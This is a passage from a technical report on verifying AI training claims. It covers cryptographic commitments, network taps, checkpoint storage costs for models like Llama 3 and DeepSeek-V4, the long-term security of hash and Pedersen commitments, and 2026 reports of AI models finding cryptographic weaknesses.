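Suppose server 1 computes the first half of a model's layers and sends the resulting array to server 2. The developer commits to the array, and a tap on the cable separately hashes the traffic carrying it. When the inspector selects an entry in the array, the developer has to open both commitments and show that they contain the same number. An invented calculation would have no matching traffic. The plan is stronger if the inspector owns the tap. A weaker version uses a programmable network card in the developer's server to do the hashing with signed software, which is easier to install but easier for a powerful opponent to subvert.

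The plan could turn the unreadable traffic inside a training cluster into evidence if someone works out where each number of an array appears on the cable. Nvidia's communication library has no fixed public format for this. The arrangement of the bytes depends on the library's settings, and the cable often carries partial sums instead of finished arrays. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest using a modified library, an extra program that rearranges the data for the tap, or a special mode supplied by Nvidia. The taps also capture only traffic between servers. Chips inside the same server exchange results over their own connections, so the inspector still has only the developer's record of those exchanges.

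### Limits declared before training

A developer can add promises to the opening commitment, such as a maximum number of operations or steps, or a statement that the run will include no reinforcement learning. Every later proof about a step then includes a running total. For operations, the step's count is added to the previous total, and the proof fails if the sum exceeds the declared maximum. The developer accepts the limit before it knows how the run will go, and the inspector can discover a violation during training.

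Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to exceed such a limit secretly:

| What the developer does | What exposes it | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses wider layers than declared | The weight arrays have the wrong shape | One opening |
| Uses more layers than declared | The last declared layer doesn't lead to the recorded gradients | One test of a step |
| Trains on more data than declared | Some batches contain items missing from the committed dataset | 2 for ten times the data, 7 for twice, 49 for 10% more |
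| Trains for more steps than declared | The tap counts more exchanges than the chain has links | A comparison of two numbers |

The numbers of tests given for extra data are for a 99% chance of detection. Smaller additions would take many more tests to detect, about 4,600 for 0.1% more data. This hardly matters for a limit on computation, because 0.1% more data means only about 0.1% more operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking such a limit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for testing 500 to 1,000 complete steps.

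A developer could still get around the count, because the running total starts at zero and the plan does not yet prove where the starting weights came from. The developer could do half of the training in secret on other chips, commit to the result as its "starting weights", and pass the first-step test with them. The declared run would then stay below the limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem to a later version. For a model trained from scratch, the seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the dataset could prevent this, because the developer would have to show that a public generator had produced its starting weights.

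### Measured and projected costs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the developer's extra work would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights on a $100 million budget. Most of this comes from making training exactly repeatable, an overhead they measured at 1.6% to 8.2% in their eight-chip test on a much smaller model.

The figure of 0.5% to 1.5% for hashing is a projection. For every 2,048 tokens, the six arrays in all 126 layers total about 35 gigabytes. An H100 could hash them in 0.3 to 0.45 seconds while it runs a training step of about one second. The projection assumes an optimised program that nobody has yet tested on a realistic run. A simpler version would add 1.6% to 3.3%, bringing the total to between 3% and 12%. The estimate leaves out the taps and the slower communication that exact repetition may require when the chips in a server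 share individual multiplications.

The inspector's tests would cost extra. Proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours and cost $14,000, while checking one operation would take 20 seconds and cost $12. Running 10,000 of these small checks, 600 medium ones and 10 proofs of complete steps would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. These figures were calculated from assumed speeds, not measured.

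These percentages are lower than Liu and Sharma's 19%, but the figures aren't really comparable. Liu and Sharma timed a complete working system, including its replays, while Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues added up measurements and estimates for parts that nobody has yet put together.

### Thirteen open problems

The June plan covers only dense pre-training. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text, and a dense model uses all its weights for every token. Many of the largest models instead have many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Those few are selected as the model runs, so the developer would have to commit to the selections as well. The plan also excludes runs spread over several data centres, because the inspector may not be able to tap every link between them.

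Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these extensions among thirteen open problems. Three concern the proofs, two concern exact repetition and the different types of chip, and four concern the taps and other hardware. Another three involve extending the plan to mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several sites. The last is to build a tool that translates ordinary training code into the specification.

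They think the greatest risk is that proving a complete backward pass in the chips' own arithmetic will turn out to be impossible, in which case they would have to redesign the protocol. Nobody has yet done it, even for a model with a million weights. They still expect that a deployable proof of concept is possible within about three years, compared with six to ten for new chips designed for verification. Wang is less confident in a funding request on Manifund, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), and writes that the most likely failure is that the secure protocols are too expensive and the affordable ones are open to attack. Prototypes had not yet been built.

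Reinforcement learning is the most pressing extension because it was also the gap in the 2023 tests. Liu and Sharma's recorder hashes each batch when the chips use it, so it doesn't need the whole dataset in advance and could in principle record reinforcement learning. But the record would show only that the developer trained on certain attempts at a task, not that the model had made them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the developer also commit to the random seeds the model uses to write its attempts. The weights and the seed then determine every word, so an inspector can check whether the model wrote a given attempt. They would begin with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed program can mark the answers and the developer doesn't have to prove how it trained a second model to judge them.

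## What to record, how finely, and what storage costs

A hash of a training step takes up 32 bytes, however large the model is. But an inspector needs the data and weights it was computed from to check it, and for a large model these take up thousands of terabytes. The developer has to decide what to keep during the run, long before anyone knows what an inspector will ask.

### Five questions and the records they need

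Baker and colleagues divide the checking of AI rules into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a model has the history its developer declares, that it has the properties the rules require, that known chips did no other large job, and that nobody is running a hidden data centre. A developer's records can help with the first three. In 2036 an inspector would probably ask some version of these questions:

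| Question | Records the developer must have kept | Other evidence the inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| How much computation did the run use? | Model dimensions, batch sizes, number of steps, and chip-hours for every job, including restarts | Replays of some steps, and readings of power or traffic |
| Which data did the model learn from? | The documents, their order in the batches, every change of the mix, and the cleaning code | Replays of random steps |
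| Which methods did the developer use? | Code, settings, optimizer values, graders, and the model's own attempts at tasks | Replays from every stage of training |
| Which models did it come from? | Hashes of starting weights, teacher models, graders, and any checkpoints the developer averaged | The records of those other models |
| Did the developer leave anything out? | A log of every chip for every hour, with failed runs and experiments | A complete list of chips, and memory snapshots or network taps |

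Such records can easily be incomplete. A compute log has to account for failures, idle time and repeated steps as carefully as for training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of faulty hardware. The chips still spent more than 90% of that time on useful training. At the speeds Meta reports, the whole run needed about 26 million chip-hours, so the lost time could have come to almost 3 million more. That would be enough for a hidden run of about 4 × 10^24 operations.

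A developer can also report more computation than it performed. Baker and colleagues mention two ways: claiming to have run the same job more often than it did, and declaring code full of calculations that it never carried out. If the log contains hashes of each job's inputs and outputs, an inspector can at least look for duplicates. Unused calculations are harder to spot, and finding them requires checking the code.

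The data also changed during the run. Meta added more non-English text and mathematics, brought in newer web pages near the end, and reduced the share of sources that turned out to be poor. A single root published before the first step could not have covered these changes. The developer would need to publish a new root at every change, along with the step number at which the change took effect.

Lineage is the easiest thing to record incorrectly. Meta made its finished pre-trained model by averaging several late checkpoints. Over six rounds of further training, it also averaged models from experiments with different data or settings. No training step produced those averages, so a chain of training steps would not include the released model's hash. The record has to name the checkpoints that went into each average, and the developer has to keep them so that an inspector can recompute the average,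 which takes minutes.

### The size of one run

The storage needed depends on the number of training steps. Meta used batches of 4 million tokens for the first 252 million tokens, batches of 8 million until 2.87 trillion, and batches of 16 million after that. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Meta's budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

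```
252 million   /  4 million  =         63 steps
2.87 trillion /  8 million  ≈    359,000 steps
12.8 trillion / 16 million  ≈    798,000 steps
total                       ≈  1,157,000 steps
```

This agrees with Meta's learning-rate schedule, which covered 1.2 million steps. With this many steps, each one takes less computation to check than it would in a run of 100,000. Emulating one step on a thousand ordinary server processors would take about six hours instead of nearly three days, and a sample of 300 would take about ten weeks.

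A chain with one 32-byte hash per step takes 37 megabytes. The total rises to 28 gigabytes if the developer also keeps roots for six arrays in each of the 126 layers, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, and one root covers the whole batch.

The weights are far larger. At two bytes per weight, one copy takes up 810 gigabytes, and a copy from every step would take up 937 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). That is almost four times the capacity of the 240-petabyte storage system that Meta built for training these models. With 16,384 chips, a step took about six seconds, and the system could write a copy in less than half a second. It would have been fast enough to save every copy, but would have been full after 20 days.

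An exact replay needs the optimizer values as well. *TierCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering from crashes, counts 14 bytes per weight for the common Adam optimizer. The 16-bit weight used in computation takes two bytes, and a more precise 32-bit copy and two running averages take four bytes each. For 405 billion weights, this comes to 5.7 terabytes per save. The 16-bit weights are normally a rounded version of the 32-bit ones, so a developer that records the rounding rule could leave them out and reduce the storage by a seventh. The position in the data and the random seeds take almost no space.

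The training data is small by comparison. Meta's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, too many for two bytes, so a developer would typically store each token in four. The whole dataset, in training order, then takes up 63 terabytes. Hashing it adds little:

- With one leaf for every sequence of 8,192 tokens, there are 1.9 billion leaves, or 61 gigabytes.
- With one leaf for every document there are about 10 billion, or 330 gigabytes, if documents are as long on average as those in the Olmo 3 mix.
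- Storing the upper levels of both trees roughly doubles these figures. The developer can instead recompute them when it needs them.
- A list showing which part of which document went into each sequence takes up about 200 gigabytes, at 16 bytes per part.

The total is about one terabyte. The developer doesn't have to store the salts if it derives each one from a single secret key and the leaf's number, but losing that key would mean losing every salt.

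Raw web pages take far more storage than their hashes. The Olmo 3 team started from 252.6 billion web documents. Their hashes would fill 8 terabytes, but the pages themselves would take up 2.5 petabytes even at 10 kilobytes each. To let inspectors repeat the filtering, a developer needs either the pages or a public archive that still has them.

### Prices

The cheapest archive in *Amazon S3 Glacier storage classes*, from Amazon's cloud company AWS, costs $0.00099 per gigabyte per month, or about $119 per terabyte for ten years. AWS already spreads each file over several separate sites in one region. A second copy, in another region or with another company, would bring the total to about $240 per terabyte. Retrieval takes 12 to 48 hours and costs extra, which hardly matters for an inspection.

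These prices may not last for ten years, and storage hardware has recently become more expensive. According to Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*, a 30-terabyte hard disk cost $1,216 in August 2026, compared with $495 a year earlier. A solid-state drive of the same size cost $22,600. The two main makers of large hard disks had sold out through 2027. The drive prices come from VDURA, which sells storage systems that combine both kinds of drive.

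Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training a model like the largest Llama. If training costs $100 million, each step costs about $86. Storing two copies of the training data, its trees and the final weights would cost about $15,000 over ten years, or 0.015% of the training cost. Storing two copies of the weights from every step would cost $223 million, more than twice the cost of training.

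### How far apart to save

Between these extremes, the developer can save the full training state every so often and count on replays to fill the gaps. Wider spacing makes storage cheaper and each replay more expensive:

| Full save every | Storage | Two copies for ten years | Replay of one interval | Time on 1,024 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 6,560 PB | $1.6 billion | $86 | 1.6 minutes |
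| 100 steps | 66 PB | $16 million | $8,600 | 2.6 hours |
| 1,000 steps | 6.6 PB | $1.6 million | $86,000 | 26 hours |
| 10,000 steps | 0.66 PB | $160,000 | $860,000 | 11 days |

The times assume that the inspector has a sixteenth as many chips as the original run used, running at the same efficiency, and can still add the gradients in the original order.

Which spacing is cheapest depends on how many intervals inspectors will eventually replay. Let T be the number of steps in the run, s the cost of keeping one save, c the cost of replaying one step, n the number of intervals that inspectors will replay, and k the spacing. Then

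```
total cost = s·T/k + n·c·k

cheapest k = √( s·T / (n·c) )
```

Here s is about $1,350 and c is $86. The best spacing is about 1,300 steps for ten replays and about 250 for 300 replays. Doubling the best spacing raises the total cost by only a quarter, so the developer doesn't have to get it exactly right. The bigger problem is that the developer pays for the storage, while the inspector may have to pay for the replays. A developer left to choose would save checkpoints rarely, so the rules should probably fix the spacing.

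Recording a hash at every step makes it more tolerable to save checkpoints far apart. An inspector who doubts a particular step can replay training from the last checkpoint before it, compare hashes along the way, and stop at that step. On average, this means replaying half the interval between checkpoints. If the developer departed from the reported training earlier in the interval, the first mismatched hash shows where.

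A developer could also save only the weights. Saving them every 1,000 steps would take up 0.94 petabytes and cost about $220,000. The weights are enough for the memorization test that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023, but an exact replay can't start without the optimizer values.

*BitSnap* (2025) compresses the weights in a checkpoint by a factor of 16 and the optimizer values by a factor of 2. The optimizer values make up twelve of the fourteen bytes per parameter, so the whole save shrinks by only a little more than half. *BitSnap* also relies partly on quantization, which discards digits. The developer can resume training from such a save, but a replay from it would not produce the recorded hash, so an archive for inspections needs lossless saves. *LayerCheck* (2026) reduces the work by not rewriting layers that have hardly changed. It too is designed for recovery after a crash, and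 a save that mixes layers from different steps would not give an inspector the model's exact state at any one step.

### Rolling windows

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer keep the weights from the last 100 steps and delete older ones. This takes 81 terabytes, a negligible cost. At six seconds per step, however, an inspector would have only ten minutes to choose a step and send the challenge before its weights were deleted. A one-day window would cover about 14,600 steps and take up almost 12 petabytes, and those weights would still be gone by 2036. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recognise that sampling from the whole run requires either every snapshot or permanent checkpoints from which the developer can repeat the steps exactly.

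The window becomes more useful if somebody draws the sample before the developer deletes anything. In Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the developer uses a public random number after each epoch to choose which segments to keep, and deletes the rest. For their networks of 300,000 weights, this reduced peak storage from 2,312 to 140 megabytes in one case and from 292 to 60 in another. These models are tiny, but the method does not depend on model size. When training a language model on data that is mostly used only once, the developer could do the same every hour instead of every epoch.

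Suppose public random numbers select 300 steps of the Llama run in this way, and the developer keeps the full training state from just before each one. These states take up 1.7 petabytes, and storing two copies for ten years costs about $400,000. Replaying all 300 steps costs about $26,000 and, by the usual sampling rule, gives an inspector a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of the steps. If the developer saved the state only every 1,000 steps, the same test would require replaying all or part of 300 intervals and would cost many millions of dollars.

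The developer has to hold every full state until the random number arrives. With one number per minute, that is about ten states, or 57 terabytes, but writing them would use about half of the sustained speed of Meta's storage system. *LayerCheck* saves the state at every step as a stress test. The developer could avoid most of this writing by learning shortly after each step whether to copy the state, while it is still in the chips' memory.

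To answer a question about one particular weekend, though, the developer needs regular saves as well as a random sample. The regular saves could then be 10,000 steps apart. The two sets together take up about 2.4 petabytes and cost $560,000, roughly a third as much as saving every 1,000 steps.

### A large open-weight model of 2026

Models that send each token through only a few experts have a different balance between computing and storage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens with the Muon optimizer. Muon keeps one running value per weight where Adam keeps two, according to *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another model trained with Muon. If the developer stores that value and a master copy of the weights in 32 bits each, a full save needs 10 bytes per weight, or 16 terabytes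 for DeepSeek-V4.

The training took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, a quarter as many as for Llama. At the same price per operation, it would have cost about $25 million. With batches of 16 million tokens, the run would have about two million steps, and a full save every 1,000 steps would fill 33 petabytes. Storing two copies for ten years would cost $7.8 million, or 31% of the cost of training, compared with 1.6% for Llama.

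This is because storage depends on all the weights, while computation depends on the active ones. Each replayed step therefore also takes little compute, so the developer can save less often. For ten replays, the formula gives an interval of about 8,000 steps between saves. The whole run then has about 260 saves, which reduces storage to 4.1 petabytes and its cost to $980,000, or 4% of the training cost.

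*Kimi K3* describes an even larger Chinese model, with 2.8 trillion weights. With the same optimizer and precision, each checkpoint would take 28 terabytes. In 92 of its 93 layers, the model picks 16 of 896 experts for every token. Recording each choice in two bytes would take 2.9 kilobytes per token, more than 700 times as much as the token itself. The developer should therefore store only a hash of the choices, since a replay can recompute them.

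### Reinforcement learning

All these budgets cover only pre-training. To check the attempts that a model learns from in reinforcement learning, an inspector needs several more records:

- The attempts. Each needs the task, the full text the model wrote, the random seed, the score, and a note of which version of the weights wrote it. The developer should keep the attempts it rejected as well, since it could otherwise steer the training by choosing among them.
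- The environments. A model that learns to write software works inside small virtual computers, whose starting contents the developer can store once and hash. It has to log the answers from any outside source, such as a web search, because nobody will be able to repeat the search in 2036.
- The graders. A fixed program that runs tests is easy to keep. If another model does the grading, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would require a separate commitment to that model's training. Some methods also use a frozen reference model to stop the trained one from drifting too far, and the record has to identify it.
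- The changing weights. An inspector can confirm that the model wrote an attempt only with the weights it had at the time. If the developer updates the weights while attempts are still in progress, one text may come from several versions, and the log has to mark where each begins.

The text itself needs little space. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter codepointer, says that the model's reinforcement learning used 51 million virtual computers. If each hosted one attempt and every attempt filled the model's whole context of about a million tokens, the text would take up about 210 terabytes. Most attempts are surely much shorter. Storing 100 megabytes of changed files from each virtual computer would take 5 petabytes, so it is better to keep the starting contents and the commands and rebuild the files from those.

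Saving the weights is also easier in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because there are fewer steps and each takes longer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning, gives a typical step time of about 735 seconds. At that rate, a run of 2,000 steps lasts 17 days. For a model with 405 billion weights, saving the weights after every step would take 1.6 petabytes, and storing two copies for ten years would cost about $385,000. Saving the full training state instead would take 11 petabytes per copy.

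Saving slows the work down. When a save coincided with one of those steps, the step took 965 seconds. The book also advises writing to fast local drives first and copying to network storage in the background, since a 152-gigabyte model took about 50 minutes to write over the network. It warns that a download can appear to succeed but end up in temporary storage and vanish, so that the next run starts from an old checkpoint. An honest developer could then unknowingly commit to a false history. To prevent this, the training program should hash the weights it has loaded and compare the hash with the record before the first step.

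### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers also use models to write training examples in advance. Earlier versions of Llama wrote many of the examples used in its later training, and for human ratings Meta took two answers to each question from two different models. For each text, the developer should record the model that wrote it, the prompt, the seed, and the rule used to select it. A few dozen bytes per example are enough if the record refers to models and prompts by their hashes. Keeping the rejected candidates multiplies the volume of text by the number of candidates, but text takes up little storage.

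Distillation trains one model to imitate another. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match their predictions on text that the single model had written. Storing a teacher's probabilities for every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 200 kilobytes per position in the text, or 200 terabytes for a billion positions. The weights of a teacher as large as *DeepSeek-V4*'s biggest model would take 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each, so the developer should keep the teacher and recompute its predictions.

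This doesn't work when the teacher model belongs to another company and the developer can only send it questions. The developer can log the questions and answers, but an inspector can't repeat them without the other company's help. A developer could also hide where such texts came from by labeling them as its own or as ordinary web pages.

### Failed runs and small experiments

Before the main run, Meta trained a series of small models to predict how a large one would perform. The small models had up to 16 billion weights, and each took at most 10^22 operations to train, less than one three-thousandth of the computation of the main run. The final training state of the largest would take up 224 gigabytes, so storing the final states of a thousand models that size would take only 224 terabytes.

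These experiments are worth recording because they may use data that the final model never sees. To judge a new dataset, Meta took a half-trained model with 8 billion weights and trained it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new source. It also tested the effect of training on the practice questions of two mathematics benchmarks. The small model's scores improved, but Meta left benchmark training questions out of the corresponding stage of the final model's training. Only the records of the experiments can therefore show an inspector whether the developer ever used those questions.

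For most experiments, the code, the settings, a list of data hashes and the final state should be enough. An inspector can rerun a small experiment from the beginning, so there is little need for intermediate checkpoints. Failed large runs matter more because they use enough computation that a developer could hide something in them. The developer should keep at least the last complete checkpoint from each, with the same data records as for a successful run.

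### Answering customers, and network traffic

A developer has to be able to prove that a chip was answering customers' questions rather than training. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the questions and answers for a month would add about 0.01% to the cost of answering them, assuming a drive that costs $45 per terabyte. Large solid-state drives cost about 17 times as much in August 2026, which would raise the figure to about 0.3%. Storing one copy in AWS's archive for ten years would add about 0.6%.

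Raw network traffic is far bulkier than text. Cankaya and colleagues assume 80 gigabytes of traffic per second for a cluster of 200,000 chips, which is almost 7 petabytes a day. A month of it would nearly fill Meta's storage system. The developer could instead store the text and whatever else it needs to rebuild the traffic exactly, or keep the traffic for only a few days.

Privacy is probably a more serious obstacle than cost. Some customers choose a service because it stores nothing, and Baker and colleagues note that longer storage may conflict with data protection law. They suggest letting large customers keep their own logs, storing data in the customer's own country, and exempting small customers. If small customers were exempt, a developer might be able to serve them a smaller model than it declared and use the spare computation for something else without anyone noticing. The inspector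 could also pick random hashes from a list the developer supplies, without seeing the data, and the developer would then have to keep only the matching records.

### What developers keep now

Developers already save checkpoints, mainly to protect their own work. Meta saved them for recovery and debugging, and wanted to save more often to lose less work in a crash. An old checkpoint is much less useful for these purposes once the next one is complete, and the settings in *What Broke & Why* keep only the last two. But 22 of the findings in the same book came from reanalyzing saved checkpoints and logs without any new training, so developers may have a scientific reason to keep more.

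The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation that describes the training process, the type and origin of the data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and how much computation the training took. The EU's AI Office can ask for this documentation, and the developer must also publish a summary of the training content. Developers from outside the EU need a representative there who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they count as posing a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the largest Llama used almost four times that.

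These duties require developers to describe the training, but not to keep the dataset, checkpoints or compute logs, or to make cryptographic commitments to them. The Act also requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for high-risk systems in use. A developer could comply fully and have no evidence left in 2036 that its documentation was true. Publishing a hash of the documentation would at least show that nobody had rewritten it since, at almost no cost.

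### A minimum, a middle and a full record

For a run the size of Llama's, with 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning added, three levels of record seem sensible:

| | Minimum | Middle | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Tokens in order, data trees, code, settings, final weights, a hash for every step | Also a full save every 1,000 steps and the states before 300 random steps | A full save every 100 steps, the random states, and the raw web pages |
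| Later training | Code, settings, data hashes | All attempts, graders and teachers, and the weights from every step of reinforcement learning | Also the optimizer values from every step |
| Other work | A compute log | Also the final states of experiments and failed runs | Several saves from each experiment |
| Size | 65 TB | about 11 PB | about 84 PB |
| Two copies for ten years | $15,000 | $2.5 million | $20 million |

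The minimum record is cheap enough to store that a developer has little excuse for keeping less. With it, the developer could show that a document was in the committed dataset, that a released model is the one it committed to, and that its declared figures for data and computation are consistent. An inspector could also replay the first few training steps from the committed starting weights. Testing any later step would require repeating the run up to that point, which could cost up to $100 million, so in practice the inspector would have to trust the developer's claim that the committed data produced the model.

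The middle record would let an inspector test that connection at any point in the run, trace the model back to its teacher models, and check whether the model generated the attempts it learned from. It costs about 2.5% of the training budget. A developer could bring this close to 1% by making the regular saves only every 10,000 steps and relying on the random states.

The full record costs eight times as much as the middle one, mostly because it saves checkpoints more often so that replays take less compute. It would also let inspectors repeat the filtering of the web pages and examine experiments more closely. More storage can't reveal a job that the developer never logged, so money for detecting such jobs is better spent on counting chips and monitoring their traffic. Still, records that inspectors can't use today may be worth keeping. Baker and colleagues suggest storing programs securely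 until better methods of analysis exist, since a developer that knows current tests are weak may still fear the tests available in 2036.

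## Whether a commitment can still be checked years later

A developer that has kept all its files may still be unable to prove anything with them in 2036 or 2046, because by then somebody may know how to make a different file with the same hash. Outsiders can also keep the published hashes and later use faster computers to guess what they conceal. Finally, the developer may have lost the files or may refuse to show them.

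### Why an old hash can outlive its hash function

Cryptographers usually learn to find collisions, for which the developer chooses both files, long before they can find a second preimage, which is a file that matches a hash somebody has already published. The difference decides what happens to an old commitment:

1. In 2026 the developer publishes the hash of record A. Nobody can find collisions yet.
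2. In 2033 researchers discover a cheap way to find them. The developer can now produce as many colliding pairs as it likes, but each pair has a new hash, and none of these is the hash from 2026.
3. In 2036 the developer wants to present record B instead of A. It needs a second preimage, which the discovery of 2033 doesn't provide.

Suppose a hash function is secure in 2026, but by 2034 a developer can create two records with the same hash. A commitment made in 2026 is still binding, but one made in 2034 does not bind a dishonest developer, which could have prepared two such records in advance. Independent witnesses are therefore needed to confirm the date of a commitment. Haber and Stornetta's company Surety made newspaper readers its witnesses in 1995, when it began printing a weekly hash in the *New York Times*.

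Researchers have learned to make collisions for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published colliding files for MD5 in 2004, and a laptop can now make such files in seconds. For SHA-1, researchers described a theoretical attack in 2005, and Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017. By 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin could make two different chosen texts collide by adding some random-looking bytes to each, using about $45,000 of rented chips. A terabyte of weights has plenty of room for such bytes. But nobody has found a second preimage, a different file that matches the hash of a given one, for either function. The best published attack on MD5 would still take about 2^123 attempts, compared with 2^128 for blind guessing. A SHA-1 hash printed in a newspaper in 2000, before collisions were practical, therefore still ties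 its author to one file.

This argument depends on when the developer could first find collisions, which may be earlier than when the public learned of them. The spy program Flame, discovered in 2012, used an unpublished method of finding MD5 collisions. AI developers might also find collisions before the public knows how, because those with the most to commit to also have the strongest codebreaking models. An inspector can reduce the risk by supplying a random number that the developer must hash in front of the record. Any colliding pair of records prepared in advance is then useless, and the developer has only the time between receiving the number and publishing the hash to find a new one.

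### How far attacks on SHA-256 have come

SHA-256 scrambles each 64-byte block of a file in 64 steps. Cryptographers measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps, and they made unusually large advances in 2026. *Free State Words, Claws and Lists* (Porechna, Benisek and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the record for collisions stayed at 31 steps for more than a decade, and that researchers first produced an actual 31-step collision in 2024. Researchers have since produced one for 36 steps. The paper's own attack on 39 steps would take the equivalent of about 2^98.7 hash computations, too many to carry out.

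Attacks that start from a given hash have made much less progress. Wain (2026), in *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding*, found inputs that match any chosen hash for versions of SHA-256 reduced to 19 and 20 steps. The 19-step search typically took 20 seconds on one processor core, while the 20-step search took about 190 hours on a ten-core computer, so the extra step multiplied the work by more than a hundred thousand.

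| Attack on SHA-256 | Carried out | Described in theory | Blind search on all 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two files with the same hash | 36 steps | 39 steps, about 2^98.7 | 2^128 |
| A file that matches a given hash | 20 steps | 47 steps, about 2^255.6 | 2^256 |

Old commitments depend on second-preimage resistance (the second row), where the security margin is very large. Merkle trees reduce it slightly, because a developer willing to replace any one of ten billion documents can try to match any of ten billion hashes. This lowers the brute-force search from 2^256 attempts to about 2^223.

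The first row matters for future commitments. Users of SHA-1 had twelve years between the theoretical attack and the first collision. The record for SHA-256 has moved five steps in two years, so it would be unwise to count on as much warning, though Porechna and colleagues consider the security margin of the full function substantial.

### Quantum computers and Pedersen commitments

A quantum computer could find a file with a given SHA-256 hash in roughly 2^128 attempts, the square root of the usual number. 南 (2026) reports in *AI破解加密传言反转，但OpenAI模型仅用五小时完成高难度网攻测试* that an executive at the security company Tenable estimated that a machine making a trillion attempts a second would need about 800 million times the age of the universe, which is correct for 2^128 attempts. The best-known quantum method for finding collisions takes about 2^85 steps in theory, but it also needs a quantum memory with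 about 2^85 entries. It is doubtful that such a machine would ever beat ordinary computers at this task.

Pedersen commitments would fare much worse. Designers of zero-knowledge proofs like them because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum. A developer could commit to its chip-hours each month and later prove the yearly total without opening any month. The scheme uses two public numbers, g and h, in a kind of arithmetic where raising a number to a power is easy but working out the exponent from the result is hard. To commit to m, the developer picks a random r and publishes

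```
C = g^m · h^r
```

A Pedersen commitment to a value m is C = g^m h^r, where r is chosen at random. For every possible m there is some r that gives the same C, so no amount of computing power can reveal m from C alone. The commitment is binding if the developer can't later open it with a different m. This depends on nobody knowing the exponent x for which h = g^x. Finding x is a discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve.

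Suppose the developer learns that x is 3, so that C = g^(m + 3r). A commitment to 5 with r = 4 is g^17, and so is a commitment to 2 with r = 5. The developer can therefore open the same C as 5, 2 or any other number.

An early date does not protect a Pedersen commitment, because a developer who computes x in 2036 can give a false opening of any old commitment made with the same g and h, including one from 2026. A developer that uses Pedersen commitments should therefore publish a salted hash of m and r next to each one before anybody can compute x, so that the hash keeps the number fixed.

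Quantum computers could also forge the digital signatures on most of today's dated receipts. A developer with one could create a receipt dated 2026 for a record it wrote in 2036, so receipts need renewal too.

### What AI systems broke in 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how a Claude model weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, after about 60 hours of work. The model also made the best attack of its type on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, 200 to 800 times faster. It achieved less against hash functions, improving existing attacks on SHA-1 and Poseidon by less than a factor of ten.

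*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 191 codebreaking tasks for AI models, including 50 hash functions that lost the competition from which the US standards agency NIST chose SHA-3, the newer alternative to SHA-256. In November the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its unreleased model had found the first practical collisions for one of these functions, Waterfall-256, in 0.045 seconds on one processor core, and had also broken another, Blender-256 (Faisal, 2026, *MiniMax Says Its Secret AI Model Cracked Cryptographic Puzzles*). Nobody relies on either function, but both had gone without a practical break since the competition.

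*LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives reasons to expect that the main hash functions will remain secure. Aumasson helped design one of them, BLAKE3, so he isn't neutral. He argues that these functions have no mathematical structure for a clever model to exploit. BLAKE3 is a long series of additions, bit rotations and bitwise comparisons, which designers mix because each disrupts the patterns the others leave. Much of the work on attacking such functions also involves running experiments to find small statistical biases, and people have already spent thousands of hours on these experiments.

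He makes an exception for Poseidon and similar functions. Their designers gave them a simple algebraic form so that zero-knowledge proofs about them would take little computation, and an attacker may be able to exploit that form. A developer that wants such proofs could build one tree with Poseidon and another with SHA-256 over the same pieces, and publish both roots. If Poseidon is broken, the old proofs can no longer be trusted, but the SHA-256 root still fixes the record.

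The question became more urgent on November 30, when Anthropic released four papers about lattices, the mathematical objects behind NIST's new standards for encryption and signatures that should resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes a faster quantum attack on two of these standards, though the attack would still take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice encryption.

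On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that both companies had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding the details. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

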